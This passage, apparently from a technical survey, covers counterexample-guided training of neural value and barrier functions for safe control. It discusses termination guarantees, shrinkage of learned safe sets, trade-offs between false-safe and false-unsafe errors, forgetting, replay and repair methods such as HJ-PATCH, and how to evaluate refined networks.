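The same idea gives a stopping argument for any number of variables. Let g(x) measure the violation at state x, so that g is at least zero at a counterexample. For one-step exits, g(x) is the smaller of W(x) and −W(F(x)), where W is the learned value and F(x) is the next state. The argument has two premises:

- After every retraining, g is at most −m at all stored counterexamples.
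- In every round, g changes by at most L per unit of distance between states.

If the verifier then returns a new counterexample x, its distance from any stored counterexample xᵢ satisfies

m ≤ g(x) − g(xᵢ) ≤ L · |x − xᵢ|.

The new state is therefore at least m/L from every earlier one. A bounded region can hold only finitely many states that far apart, so the loop must stop.

To bound the number of counterexamples, let r = m/L and measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. Boxes of side r centred on the counterexamples do not overlap. If the states lie in a unit cube, all the boxes fit inside a cube of side 1 + r, so there are at most (1 + 1/r)ⁿ counterexamples in n dimensions. For r = 0.1 the bound is 11ⁿ, which is 121 in two dimensions, about 1.8 million in six and about 35 trillion in thirteen.

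The bound is usually far too high. In the car example, m is 0.01 and L is 2, so the bound is 40,401 counterexamples, but the loop needed only seven. It needed so few because each change to the value of a corrects states at all speeds, while the bound is based only on corrections close to the stored state.

A solver with a numerical tolerance needs a larger margin. If it can report any state where g > −δ, the spacing falls to (m − δ)/L, so m must exceed δ. Otherwise the solver can return a stored state again, and the loop makes no progress.

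The true value function satisfies the exit condition with no margin at states on its boundary. To get a margin, a loop must therefore accept a smaller safe set or, like CARe, use a looser condition. CARe's training target is 95% of the residual bound ε₂. With ε₂ = 0.2, meeting that target at every stored counterexample would leave a margin of 0.01. In a unit cube with two state variables and time, and with L = 1, the argument would then limit the number of counterexamples to about a million, while CARe's verifier found two.

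### Why neural networks escape the argument

Gradient descent reduces a loss over many points, and that loss can fall while the network still violates the condition at a stored counterexample. The verifier may then return the same counterexample. A program can easily check the stored counterexamples and continue training until all of them pass, but then the training step may never finish. CARe's experiment ended this way, when fine-tuning could not reach the next target. The cause of such a failure is unclear, because a network of that size may be unable to fit the counterexamples, or the optimiser may have failed to find weights that fit them.

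The assumption of a fixed L is just as doubtful. In the puck's corridor, a smooth network has a residual of about 0.5 at its rounded peak when half a second remains. Suppose the loop requires residuals below 0.2 everywhere and below 0.15 at stored counterexamples. The verifier returns the peak as a counterexample. Training can meet the requirement at that state by moving the peak a millimetre to one side, which leaves the state on a slope where the equation holds. The residual then rises from 0.15 to 0.5 within a millimetre, so L is at least 350 per metre. The verifier returns the new peak, and the next shift can be even smaller. The counterexamples get closer together as L grows, and the loop never reaches a network that passes.

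For networks with ReLU units, the residual has no finite L, because the gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off. The exit condition avoids this problem because it uses only the network's values, not its gradient. Limits on the weights would then keep L bounded, because a ReLU network's value changes no faster than the product of its layers' norms. For example, if a network has three layers, each with a norm of at most 5, L is at most 125. With L at 125 and m at 0.01, the packing bound for six variables is about 4 × 10²⁴. The loop is therefore guaranteed to stop, but not within any useful time.

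### Ruling out candidates instead of states

Ravanbakhsh proves termination by counting failed candidate functions instead of counterexamples. The candidates are weighted sums of fixed terms such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and the loop searches for the coefficients. At each stored counterexample, a new candidate must keep a certain quantity below −ε, not just below zero. If this quantity changes by at most A per unit change in the coefficients, then when a candidate fails at a state, all candidates within ε/A of it fail the stricter condition there. Each round therefore removes a ball of candidates, so if the set of possible coefficients is bounded, the loop must stop after finitely many rounds.

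The terms are fixed in advance, so A cannot grow from round to round as L can. But the worst-case number of rounds is exponential in the number of coefficients. The value network that Yang and colleagues used for the six-variable robot arm has about 1,300 weights, so the same argument would put about 1,300 in the exponent, compared with 6 in the packing argument.

If no candidate meets the stricter condition, Ravanbakhsh suggests halving ε and searching again. Each search ends, but the series of searches may go on forever if the only solutions have no margin.

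In practice, a basic version of the loop failed on most of the benchmarks because successive candidates were nearly identical. An improved version first asked the solver for states with a large violation, since these rule out more candidates at once, and lowered the required size only when the solver found none. In one example with two state variables and two coefficients, the third candidate passed.

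### Cutting-plane learners

A learner can do much better if the condition at each state is linear in the coefficients. The car function p − av² − bv from the previous section has this property if the condition is that full braking never lowers the value. At 1 metre per second, the condition for a step of a tenth of a second is

0.19(a − 0.5) + 0.1b ≥ 0.

The pairs (a, b) that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a straight line. Every counterexample adds such a line, with the failed candidate on the excluded side. The line may cut only a sliver from the remaining region if the candidate was near the edge, but it must remove a substantial share if the candidate was near the centre.

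Cutting-plane methods therefore always propose a central point. With the centre of gravity, each cut removes at least 36% of the remaining volume, but this point is expensive to compute. Ravanbakhsh instead uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, whose volume shrinks by at least a ninth per round. If there are r coefficients between −Δ and Δ, and the valid ones contain a ball of radius δ, the search takes at most

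r · ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8)

rounds. For Δ/δ = 1,000, that is about 59 rounds per coefficient, or 587 for ten coefficients. The number of rounds is now proportional to the number of coefficients instead of exponential in it.

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) applies a cutting-plane method to stability proofs. The method uses the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of the slacks in all the inequalities found so far.

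These methods need the set of valid coefficients to be convex, but it may not be when there is a choice of controls. If either of two controls can satisfy the condition at a state, the allowed coefficients form a union of two half-spaces. Ravanbakhsh restores convexity with a demonstrator, such as a model predictive controller, that picks one control for each counterexample. A failed search then rules out only functions that work with the demonstrator's choices and have some slack.

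Central points also tend to be conservative. In the car example, the valid pairs are those with b ≥ 0 and 1.9(a − 0.5) + b ≥ 0. The true value function, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, is at the corner of this region. A point further inside, such as a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, is valid but requires 0.7 metres instead of 0.5 to stop from 1 metre per second. The slack that guarantees termination therefore moves the learner away from the true value function.

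### Tuning the last layer of a network

The output of a neural network is linear in the weights of its last layer. *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) uses this linearity to combine ordinary training with a cutting-plane search to look for a barrier function for a system with a fixed controller.

Their network has several outputs, B₁ to Bₘ. With positive values meaning safe, the conditions are:

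- All outputs are at least zero at every starting state.
- B₁ is negative at every unsafe state.
- B(F(x)) ≥ A · B(x) at every state x, where A is a matrix with no negative entries.

The last condition keeps all the outputs at or above zero along any trajectory from a starting state, so the trajectory cannot enter the unsafe set while it remains in the region under study. Using several outputs makes the method more flexible. In one example, two linear functions prove safety where a single function would have to be quadratic.

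Chen and colleagues first train the whole network and A by gradient descent. If verification fails, they freeze A and every layer except the last. The conditions at each state are then linear in the last layer's weights. The learner proposes the analytic centre of the set of weights that satisfy the conditions at all stored states, and the verifier searches for the worst violation of each condition.

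If the last layer has k weights and the set of valid settings contains a ball of radius ε, the search finds a valid setting in at most on the order of k²/ε² rounds. The number of state variables does not appear in this bound, although having more of them can make each verifier run slower. The two networks in the experiments have 55 and 210 weights in their last layers, so for the same ε the bound is about 15 times larger for the second.

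The guarantee covers only refinement of the last layer. If the stored states rule out every setting of that layer while the other layers are frozen, Chen and colleagues retrain the whole network. This outer loop can run out of rounds and return a network without a proof. Before each retraining, they shrink the old weights and add noise, because networks retrained from their old weights often generalise worse.

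The method was run eight times on each problem, with a two-hour limit. One verifier uses mixed-integer programming, and the other, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with repeated splitting of the problem. The table gives the number of successful runs.

| System | State variables | Verifier | With last-layer search | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | Mixed-integer | 5 | 3 |
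| Double integrator | 2 | α,β-CROWN | 4 | 1 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | Mixed-integer | 8 | 8 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | α,β-CROWN | 6 | 1 |

With only eight runs, five successes against three is weak evidence of a difference, but six against one is stronger. Even with the search, nearly half of the runs on the two-variable system failed, either because the frozen layers allowed no valid last layer or because time ran out.

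The quadrotor was easier despite its six variables, perhaps because the proof covered only very small regions. The starting positions filled a box of 2 by 10 by 5 centimetres, and the unsafe positions filled another small box nearby.

### Stopping when progress stops

An algorithm can also guarantee termination by stopping when progress stalls, even if it has not found a solution. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train a network on sampled trajectories to satisfy conditions similar to those for a barrier function. They track the lowest worst-case loss so far and stop when a step fails to reduce it by more than a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a loss that starts at 5 and cannot fall below zero can have fewer than 500 such reductions, so training must end.

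The termination result assumes that the worst-case loss has a minimum for every set of samples and that no single trajectory has positive probability. Rickard and colleagues also assume that an initial phase can satisfy the conditions that do not depend on the trajectories, such as having the correct sign on the unsafe set. For a neural network, this last assumption again relies on gradient descent succeeding.

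Stopping under this rule is weak evidence of a good solution, because a single step that fails to improve the loss ends training, even if the loss has not reached zero. Rickard and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm reaches even a local minimum, but they conjecture that it does with a suitable step size.

The guarantee of validity is probabilistic. The algorithm records which trajectories it used to change the direction of training, and training on those alone would have produced the same network. The upper bound on the probability that a new trajectory violates the conditions is lower when fewer trajectories are recorded. If 50 of 1,000 are recorded, the bound is at least 5%. The guarantee applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

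### When the network chooses its own training points

Steer2Reach trains on states that its current controller visits, rather than on a list of counterexamples that it could exhaust. Every update therefore changes the distribution of later training points. Park and Tu identify this as a case of performative prediction, in which a model influences the data it is trained on. A natural question in such cases is whether repeated retraining converges.

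Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved the basic result in *Performative Prediction* (2020). It involves three quantities:

- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. A positive γ makes the loss strongly convex, with exactly one minimum.
- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the weights or a training point change.
- s is the sensitivity of the data, the average distance that the training points move per unit change in the weights.

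Suppose two networks differ by a distance D in their weights. Their training points differ by at most sD on average, so the gradients of their losses differ by at most βsD. Because the loss has curvature γ, the retrained networks differ by at most (βs/γ)D. If

s < γ/β,

every round brings the two networks closer together, and retraining converges to a single solution.

In the simplest example, the model is one number θ fitted to the mean of its data, and the data have mean 1 + cθ. Here γ = β = 1 and s = |c|. With c = −0.5, repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and approaches 2/3. With c = −1.5, it gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, and oscillates with growing amplitude.

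Residual training of a deep network does not meet this condition. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so the loss cannot have a unique minimum. The loss can be non-convex even with a single coefficient. For the car function p − av², if a is negative, coasting appears to be the best control, and for small negative a the residual is −v regardless of a. The loss is therefore flat over those values, then falls as a rises from 0 to 0.5, which a convex function cannot do.

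The other two quantities are also hard to control. The best action usually jumps from one limit to the other when part of the gradient changes sign. The gradient of the loss then jumps too, so no finite β exists. The same jump can send a rollout left instead of right around an obstacle. Averaging over many starting states reduces the effect, but if the two routes have nearly equal values over a large region, a tiny change in the weights can redirect all the rollouts that start there.

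The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may still converge without it, as Steer2Reach's good results on several problems suggest. But convergence only produces a network that suits the states it generates, and errors can persist elsewhere.

### What data aggregation guarantees

Another approach is to keep the old data, as in DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. In each round, the current controller runs, an expert labels the states it visits with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on the data from all rounds so far.

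In the one-number example with c = −1.5, aggregation gives θ the values 1, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.39, and θ converges to 0.4. The new data in each round is a smaller share of the total, which damps the swings. With c = 1.5, θ still grows without limit, but more slowly than without aggregation.

DAgger's guarantee is based on regret. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the states visited in round i. After N rounds, the regret is

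(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ).

Regret measures how much worse the models actually used do than the best single model in hindsight. A learner is no-regret if this difference goes to zero or below as N grows. At least one of the models must then do almost as well on the states it visits as the best single model does on the combined data. This result does not require the distribution of states to converge, so it does not depend on the sensitivity s.

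Retraining on all the data is a no-regret method for bounded, strongly convex losses, but there is no such proof for deep networks trained by gradient descent. The best single model may also have a large loss if the network is too small. The guarantee holds for at least one round, which may not be the last, so one would have to test the saved networks to find a good one.

The reachability solvers differ from DAgger in how they treat old data. Steer2Reach discards each batch after one update. Feng, Qiu and Bansal's method replaces its labels, which contain errors from earlier networks. A residual-based solver avoids this problem because it can recompute residuals at old states with the current network. It could therefore aggregate its collocation points, which would require little beyond memory and the time to evaluate them.

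DAgger's main limitation for safety is that it bounds only the average error, which can hide large errors at a few states. The bound also covers only the states that the controller visits under the disturbances used in training.

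## Whether the errors disappear or move elsewhere

Retraining a network on counterexamples also changes its values at other states, including states where the values were already correct, so fixing one error can create others. The learned safe set may also shrink until it contains no unsafe states, which can replace false-safe errors with false-unsafe ones. Either outcome can look like progress if the evaluation counts only the errors that the loop was built to find.

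### A boundary that cannot bend

Suppose the braking car has speeds of up to 2 metres per second and distances of up to 2 metres. The true boundary of the safe set is the curve p = v²/2, but the network can learn only functions of the form p − cv, whose boundary is a straight line. With c = 0.5, the line crosses the curve at 1 metre per second. Above that speed, the states between the line and the curve are false-safe. Below it, they are false-unsafe. For c between 0 and 1, the areas are

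false-safe area = 4/3 − 2c + 2c³/3, false-unsafe area = 2c³/3.

| c | False-safe area | False-unsafe area | Total error | Truly safe states kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.500 | 97 |
| 0.71 | 0.155 | 0.236 | 0.390 | 91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 75 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 1.252 | 1.252 | 53 |

Retraining on false-safe states raises c until none are left at c = 1. By then the false-unsafe area has grown eightfold, and the total error has risen from 0.5 to 0.667. The total error is smallest at c = 0.71, but a loop that looks only for false-safe states continues past that point because some remain.

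A loop that searches for exits, meaning states where the car leaves the learned set, shrinks the set even more. Under full braking, p − cv changes at the rate c − v, so a car on the learned boundary leaves the set whenever its speed is above c. With c = 1, a car at p = 1.5 and v = 1.5 leaves immediately, although it needs only 1.125 metres to stop. The last exits disappear at c = 1.41, when the learned set contains 53% of the truly safe states. A verifier would accept this set, because every state in it is safe and the car can always stay inside.

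Better searches would not help here, because the straight line cannot fit the curve. Adding a v² term to the learned function would let both kinds of error reach zero.

### Shrinkage in verified networks

Yang and colleagues measured the same effect on their nine control tasks. They ran their refinement loop without any remedy for shrinkage, then with each of two remedies. The table gives the share of truly safe states in the final verified set.

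| Task | State variables | No remedy | Random-state | Entering-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2 | 0.897 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.856 | 0.952 | 0.962 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 0.671 | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 0.872 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 0.014 | 0.207 | 0.404 |
| Point Mass | 4 | 0.180 | 0.549 | 0.594 |
| Robot Dog | 5 | 0.659 | 0.865 | 0.872 |
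| Robot Arm | 6 | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.403 |

Without a remedy, the loop kept 1.4% of the safe states on Cart Pole and none on Robot Arm. It finished Robot Arm in 3,500 iterations, compared with 25,200 for the entering-state version, but the set it proved safe was empty. The Robot Arm set was still empty after Yang and colleagues added their faster search and their method for simplifying the networks.

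Random-state regularisation, the older remedy, draws states from the whole state space and adds a loss term that raises their learned values. Liu and colleagues used it for control barrier functions. It counteracts shrinkage, but it also raises the values of unsafe states, so it can create the errors that the rest of the loop is meant to remove.

Entering-state regularisation raises values only where there is evidence of safety. If a set is safe and the system can stay in it, then adding a state that is not a failure and leads into the set in one step gives another such set. In each iteration, Yang and colleagues draw 1,000 random states and keep those that satisfy

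l(x) ≥ 0.01, W(x) < 0 and W(F(x)) ≥ 0.01,

where W is the learned value and F(x) is the next state. A loss term then raises W at these states. The margins of 0.01 reduce the risk of also pulling in neighbouring states that do not qualify.

In the straight-line example with c = 1.41, a car at p = 0.66 and v = 0.5 has a learned value of −0.05. After a tenth of a second of full braking, its learned value is +0.05, so the remedy would call for adding the original state to the set. Adding it is correct, since the car needs only 12.5 centimetres to stop. But raising the value there requires lowering c, which brings back exits at higher speeds. The remedy can recover lost states only if the network is flexible enough to change one part of the boundary without changing the other.

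The evidence can also be wrong, because the next state may itself be false-safe. Yang and colleagues argue that this is rare, since the learned set usually becomes smaller than the true one early in retraining. But if the learned set shrinks until it is empty, no state can enter it, so the loss term has no effect.

Entering-state regularisation kept more safe states than the random-state version on seven of the nine tasks, but most of the differences are small and come from single runs. The difference was larger on Cart Pole, where the shares kept were 0.404 and 0.207. On Robot Arm the two kept almost the same share, but the random-state version needed 79,300 iterations, about three times as many as the entering-state version.

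Yang and colleagues list four ways in which their loop can still fail:

- The gradient search keeps finding counterexamples that training cannot eliminate, so the verifier never runs. They suggest that the search may be too inefficient, or that the network may suffer from catastrophic forgetting, which means losing what it learned earlier while training on something new.
- The search finds nothing, but the verifier keeps finding counterexamples.
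- A verifier run takes longer than the time limit.
- The learned safe set shrinks until it is empty.

### Fewer false-safe states or a different threshold

The overall error can fall while the dangerous errors increase. Givens and colleagues found an example when they compared DeepReach with MADR on the Air3D pursuit game and its six-variable form, Air6D. MADR extends DeepReach by adding labels from simulated games. The researchers also tested their own method, ConDR (Conservative DeepReach), which trains for a small positive residual, ε, to keep the learned value below the true one.

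With the residual r signed so that negative values push towards false-safe errors, ConDR's loss is the average of

max{0, ε − r} + 1.2 · min{|r − ε|, l − W} + 0.15 · max{0, r − ε}.

The first term penalises residuals below ε. The last term applies a much smaller penalty to residuals above ε, because these errors make the learned value too low. The middle term is zero if the residual equals ε or the value equals the margin l. This is a shifted version of the condition in the original equation.

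| Game | Method | False-safe (% of unsafe states) | False-unsafe (% of safe states) | Overlap of unsafe sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | DeepReach | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.939 |
| Air3D | MADR | 2.66 | 0.21 | 0.952 |
| Air3D | ConDR | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.929 |
| Air6D | DeepReach | 1.23 | 0.32 | 0.950 |
| Air6D | MADR | 1.96 | 0.40 | 0.933 |
| Air6D | ConDR | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.924 |

On Air3D, MADR's unsafe set overlaps the true one better than DeepReach's does, but MADR produces twelve times as many false-safe states. More than 91% of the states are truly safe, so a small change in the false-unsafe rate affects many states. As a share of all states, MADR reduced false-unsafe errors from 0.54% to 0.19% and raised false-safe errors from 0.02% to 0.23%. Overlap improved because it counts both kinds of error equally and their total fell by a quarter.

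MADR looks worse in these results than in the ones Teoh and colleagues reported for their own pursuit game, where almost no states could have been false-safe. They trained for 150,000 epochs with 20,000 starting states for the labels, while Givens and colleagues trained for 15,000 epochs with 500 starting states for each new set of labels. Some of the false-safe errors may come from the shorter training.

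ConDR had the fewest false-safe states in both games but more false-unsafe ones. On Air3D, its false-safe rate varied widely between runs. Four of the five runs had no false-safe errors, so the average implies a rate of about 0.45% in the fifth, twice the DeepReach average. Results varied little across three runs on Air6D, where the false-safe rate fell by a factor of 20 and the false-unsafe rate doubled.

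DeepReach could make a similar trade-off without retraining by classifying states as safe only if their learned value exceeds some positive threshold. To test whether ConDR does more than this, Givens and colleagues adjusted each network's threshold until it missed at most 1% of the unsafe states. They then compared the sizes of the resulting unsafe sets, which the table gives as percentages of the state space.

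| Unsafe set | Air3D | Air6D |
|---|---|---|
| True solution | 8.63 | 7.36 |
| DeepReach | 9.00 | 7.60 |
| MADR | 8.86 | 7.79 |
| ConDR | 8.82 | 7.63 |

On Air3D, 99% of the true unsafe set covers 8.54% of the state space, and anything a solver labels unsafe beyond that is false-unsafe. These false-unsafe states make up about 0.46% of the state space for DeepReach, 0.32% for MADR and 0.28% for ConDR. Since all three have the same false-safe rate, MADR and ConDR placed the boundary more accurately than DeepReach. MADR's original result had a better-shaped boundary but used a threshold that was too low.

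The advantage disappears on Air6D. ConDR's unsafe set is slightly larger than DeepReach's, by less than the variation between runs. False-safe errors fall sharply, but raising DeepReach's threshold would have reduced them by about as much. Givens and colleagues conclude that their method's safety does not come simply from a larger unsafe set, but only the Air3D comparison supports this.

The comparison also doesn't cover very low error rates, where the networks may rank differently. Givens and colleagues tested targets of 1%, 3% and 5%, while ConDR's own false-safe rates are below 0.1%. To reach even the 1% target, they had to lower ConDR's threshold in both games, which allowed more false-safe errors than the method normally makes.

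Removing parts of ConDR showed which of them reduce errors and which exchange one kind for another. One version kept DeepReach's ordinary loss but built the network so that its value could never exceed l. On Air3D, this reduced the false-safe rate from 0.22% to 0.14% and the false-unsafe rate from 0.59% to 0.35%. Because both rates fell, the improvement is clear without choosing a threshold. Adding the one-sided loss and the margin ε then raised the false-unsafe rate to 0.71%.

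Training with only the first term of ConDR's loss and ε = 0 produced a network that classified every state as unsafe. It had no false-safe states, and none of the sampled residuals had the dangerous sign. But with this network as the safety filter, the aircraft collided in 34.8% of runs that started from truly safe states, compared with 17.8% without a filter. The filter was always active, and it took its actions from the gradient of a useless value function.

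### How a correction spreads through the network

In a grid solution, each node has its own value. In a neural network, the same weights determine the values at all states, so a correction at one state spreads to others. If one step of gradient descent changes the learned value at state x by a small amount, the value at state y changes by approximately

k(x, y) / k(x, x)

times that amount, where k(x, y) is the dot product of the gradients of W(x) and W(y) with respect to the weights. This product is called the neural tangent kernel. *PINNACLE* (2024) uses a version of it to select collocation points that change the residual quickly.

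For the function p − cv, the only weight is c, and k(x, y) is the product of the two speeds. Lowering the value by 0.1 at 2 metres per second therefore lowers it by 0.05 at 1 metre per second, whether or not it was too high there. In a larger network, k(x, y) can also be negative. Lowering a false-safe value at x would then raise the value at y, which could create a new false-safe state there.

More weights give the network more freedom to correct one state without affecting another, but training uses that freedom only if the loss includes both states. If all the points are at x, the loss does not penalize a change at y. A network can therefore forget even when it is large enough to represent the correct function everywhere.

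### Measurements of forgetting

In *RANG*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) observed errors moving back and forth during adaptive sampling. They trained a network on the Allen-Cahn equation and redrew its 1,000 collocation points every 1,000 iterations, placing more where the residual was large. Between iterations 15,000 and 23,000 of one run, the points clustered alternately in two regions. While the network trained mainly on one region, the residual in the other rose again, so the next redraw placed more points there.

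Their remedy is to let a region keep some of its priority after its residual has fallen. At each redraw, the new priority is

max{ current residual, 0.9 × previous priority },

with the residual scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A region whose residual drops to zero still has about half its priority after seven redraws.

Over 30 runs, this memory reduced the mean squared error from 0.0209 to 0.0015, mostly by preventing the occasional very bad run. The worst error fell from 0.157 to 0.0027, while the median fell only from 0.0019 to 0.0014. On a wave equation, over 50 runs, memory also lowered the mean error but slightly raised the median. Peng and colleagues did not check whether the bad runs were the ones with the strongest oscillation, so a link between the two is plausible but unproven.

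*PINNACLE* reports forgetting when a method redraws every point, as RAD does. Its own method keeps some points from the previous round, and its results were consistently worse without them. But keeping every point slows training, and *PINNACLE* cites earlier work in which doing so also reduced accuracy.

Extending the time range can cause forgetting too. Buck and Kim (2025), in *Auto-Adaptive PINNs with Applications to Phase Transitions*, describe how a network that is accurate up to time 0.1 can lose that accuracy when training extends to 0.2. The damage is worse than in ordinary machine learning because values at later times depend on the earlier values the network has forgotten. They reduced the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ in stages as the range grew. Training a separate network for each time slice would avoid the problem but requires more computation and more weights.

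Too much protection can also hurt. When Buck and Kim applied a more precise optimiser after each time slice, the final results got worse. They suspect that the optimiser fixed the network's early behaviour so firmly that the network could not adapt to the slower changes later.

DeepReach's curriculum carries the same risk. It starts at the end of the time horizon and works backwards, and it continues to sample the times it has already learned, but less and less densely. The last tenth of the horizon receives all the sample points when the curriculum covers only that tenth, and a tenth of them when it covers the whole horizon.

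Adding a loss term can have the same effect as adding a region. *Inverse-Dirichlet Weighting Enables Reliable Training of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2021) studied networks that learn first from measurements and later from the equation. When the two losses had equal weights, the networks forgot what they had learned from the data. Adjusting the loss weights during training largely prevented this. Feng, Qiu and Bansal's solver also starts with labels and adds residuals later. It continually rebalances the two losses, which may protect it from similar forgetting.

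All these measurements come from physics equations. Yang and colleagues name forgetting as a possible cause of failure in their loop but do not measure it, so its share of the errors in reachability solvers is unknown.

### Replay

The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old training examples with new ones. Replay is especially simple for residuals because the equation supplies the target. *A multifidelity approach to continual learning for physical systems* (2023) draws points from the regions that earlier training covered and evaluates the current network's residual there. The method needs only the locations of those regions.

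Yang and colleagues' loop already includes a form of replay, since it stores its counterexamples and trains on random samples of them. But the network once misclassified all of these states, so replaying them does not protect safe states that it classified correctly from the start, which are the ones shrinkage removes. Storing some verified safe states as well would protect such states directly.

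In the straight-line example, such a state might be p = 0.75 at v = 1, which stays in the learned set only if c is at most 0.75. The loop also has to exclude the unsafe state p = 1.9 at v = 2, which requires c to be at least 0.95. No value of c satisfies both, so the training loss would level off above zero. Replay cannot fix limited capacity, but it exposes the conflict during training. Without replay, the conflict would appear only as a smaller safe set.

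Replay also makes forgetting easier to measure. *Replay-Based Continual Learning for Physics-Informed Neural Operators* (2026) trained networks on one family of lattice structures and then on another, and tracked the errors on each family separately throughout. A refinement loop could likewise track the errors on the states from each round separately.

### Repairing only part of the function

Network repair tries to correct a network's outputs on chosen inputs while changing its other outputs as little as possible. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents a method that changes one layer and guarantees that the repaired network is correct on all the chosen points or regions. It measures damage elsewhere as drawdown, the loss of accuracy on a separate set of inputs that are unlike the repaired ones and not covered by the guarantee.

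Fine-tuning with early stopping can reduce drawdown, but it may leave some of the chosen inputs uncorrected. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that even repeating a guaranteed repair on each new counterexample can go on forever if the counterexamples are not the worst violations.

*Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) avoids the problem of shared weights by repairing the value function outside the network. Its method, HJ-PATCH, starts from the learned value function and updates it locally with dynamic programming, the technique behind grid solvers. It provably converges to the largest subset of the learned safe set that a controller can keep the system inside. A correction at one state spreads to another only if the system's motion connects them.

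For the braking car with the learned boundary p = 0.5v, this largest part can be found by following the car under full braking. The learned value falls until the car slows to 0.5 metres per second and then rises, so the car must still be at least 0.25 metres from the wall at that speed. The repaired boundary is therefore p = 0.5v at speeds up to 0.5, and p = v²/2 + 0.125 above that. No false-safe states remain, so the total error is the false-unsafe area, about 0.23. The total error was 0.5 before the repair, and retraining the straight line raised it to 0.667.

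HJ-PATCH only removes states, so it cannot restore the safe states that the original boundary excluded at low speeds. The repaired set is therefore still smaller than the true one. Extending the method to enlarge a learned set is future work.

HJ-PATCH needs about a hundredth of the computation of a full grid solution, which makes it practical for systems with one or two more state variables, but the 13-variable quadrotor would still be too large. With coarse grids, a few simulated trajectories from the repaired set were unsafe. There were far fewer of these than with the original network, and about as many as with a full solution on the same kind of grid.

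### Testing a refined network

A test for moved errors needs states that the loop did not train on, drawn from the same distribution before and after refinement. Adaptive samples are unsuitable because their distribution changes with the network, so a change in the measured error may only mean that the sample points have moved.

Testing both versions of the network on the same fresh states shows which errors retraining removed and which it added. Suppose 10,000 random states are used to compare the straight-line function at c = 0.5 with the one at c = 1. On average, retraining corrects 1,042 false-safe states and makes 1,458 safe states false-unsafe. Another 208 are false-unsafe in both versions. The net change is 416 more errors, with a standard error of about √(1,042 + 1,458) = 50, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If retraining had corrected 500 states and made 500 others wrong,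 the total error would have been unchanged, and only the separate counts would have shown that the errors had moved.

Evaluations should report the false-safe and false-unsafe rates separately, along with the share of truly safe states that the learned set includes. On the seven-variable racing car, for example, residual-weighted sampling discarded most of the usable safe set without removing the failures.

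Computing these rates requires the true solution, which is rarely available for large systems. Rollouts can partly replace it. Lin and Bansal's method raises the threshold until the failure rate is below a chosen limit. The remaining sets can then be compared by size at equal safety, much as in Givens and colleagues' tests. But the result depends on the controller as well as the value function.

Givens and colleagues used the residual for their larger systems. They drew 200,000 fresh states and times and found a bound that limits the dangerous residuals on 99% of the domain, with 99.9% confidence. They then raised each network's threshold by an amount based on this bound. For the 13-variable quadrotor, the resulting unsafe set covered 7.1% of the state space with ConDR and 12.4% with DeepReach. Neither corrected safe set is proven safe, because residuals may be much larger on the remaining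 1% of the domain, and 1% is a large share when the whole unsafe set may cover less than a tenth of the state space.

The final test should also use a different falsifier from the one that supplied the counterexamples. A search that cannot reach some region will miss the errors there in both training and testing. Yang and colleagues' verifier, for example, repeatedly found errors that their gradient search had missed. In a game, an independent test also needs an adversary that does not come from the network under test.

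Givens and colleagues used two adversaries, one that always turned towards the other aircraft and one that followed the gradient of a fixed DeepReach network. On Air6D, from starting states known to be safe, ConDR's collision rate was 2.1% against the simple pursuer and 7.8% against the learned one, compared with 3.4% and 9.8% for DeepReach. ConDR had the lower rate against both, but a test with only the simple pursuer would have missed most of the collisions. The test with the learned adversary may still understate DeepReach's collision rate, since networks trained in the same way can share errors.

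Several training runs are necessary too, because an average can hide an outlier like ConDR's on Air3D. The final test states must not be used to decide when to stop. If the loop checks the same 10,000 states after every round and keeps the network with the lowest error, that error will tend to be too low, because the selection favours networks that happened to do well on those states. Testing the chosen network once on a separate sample avoids this bias.
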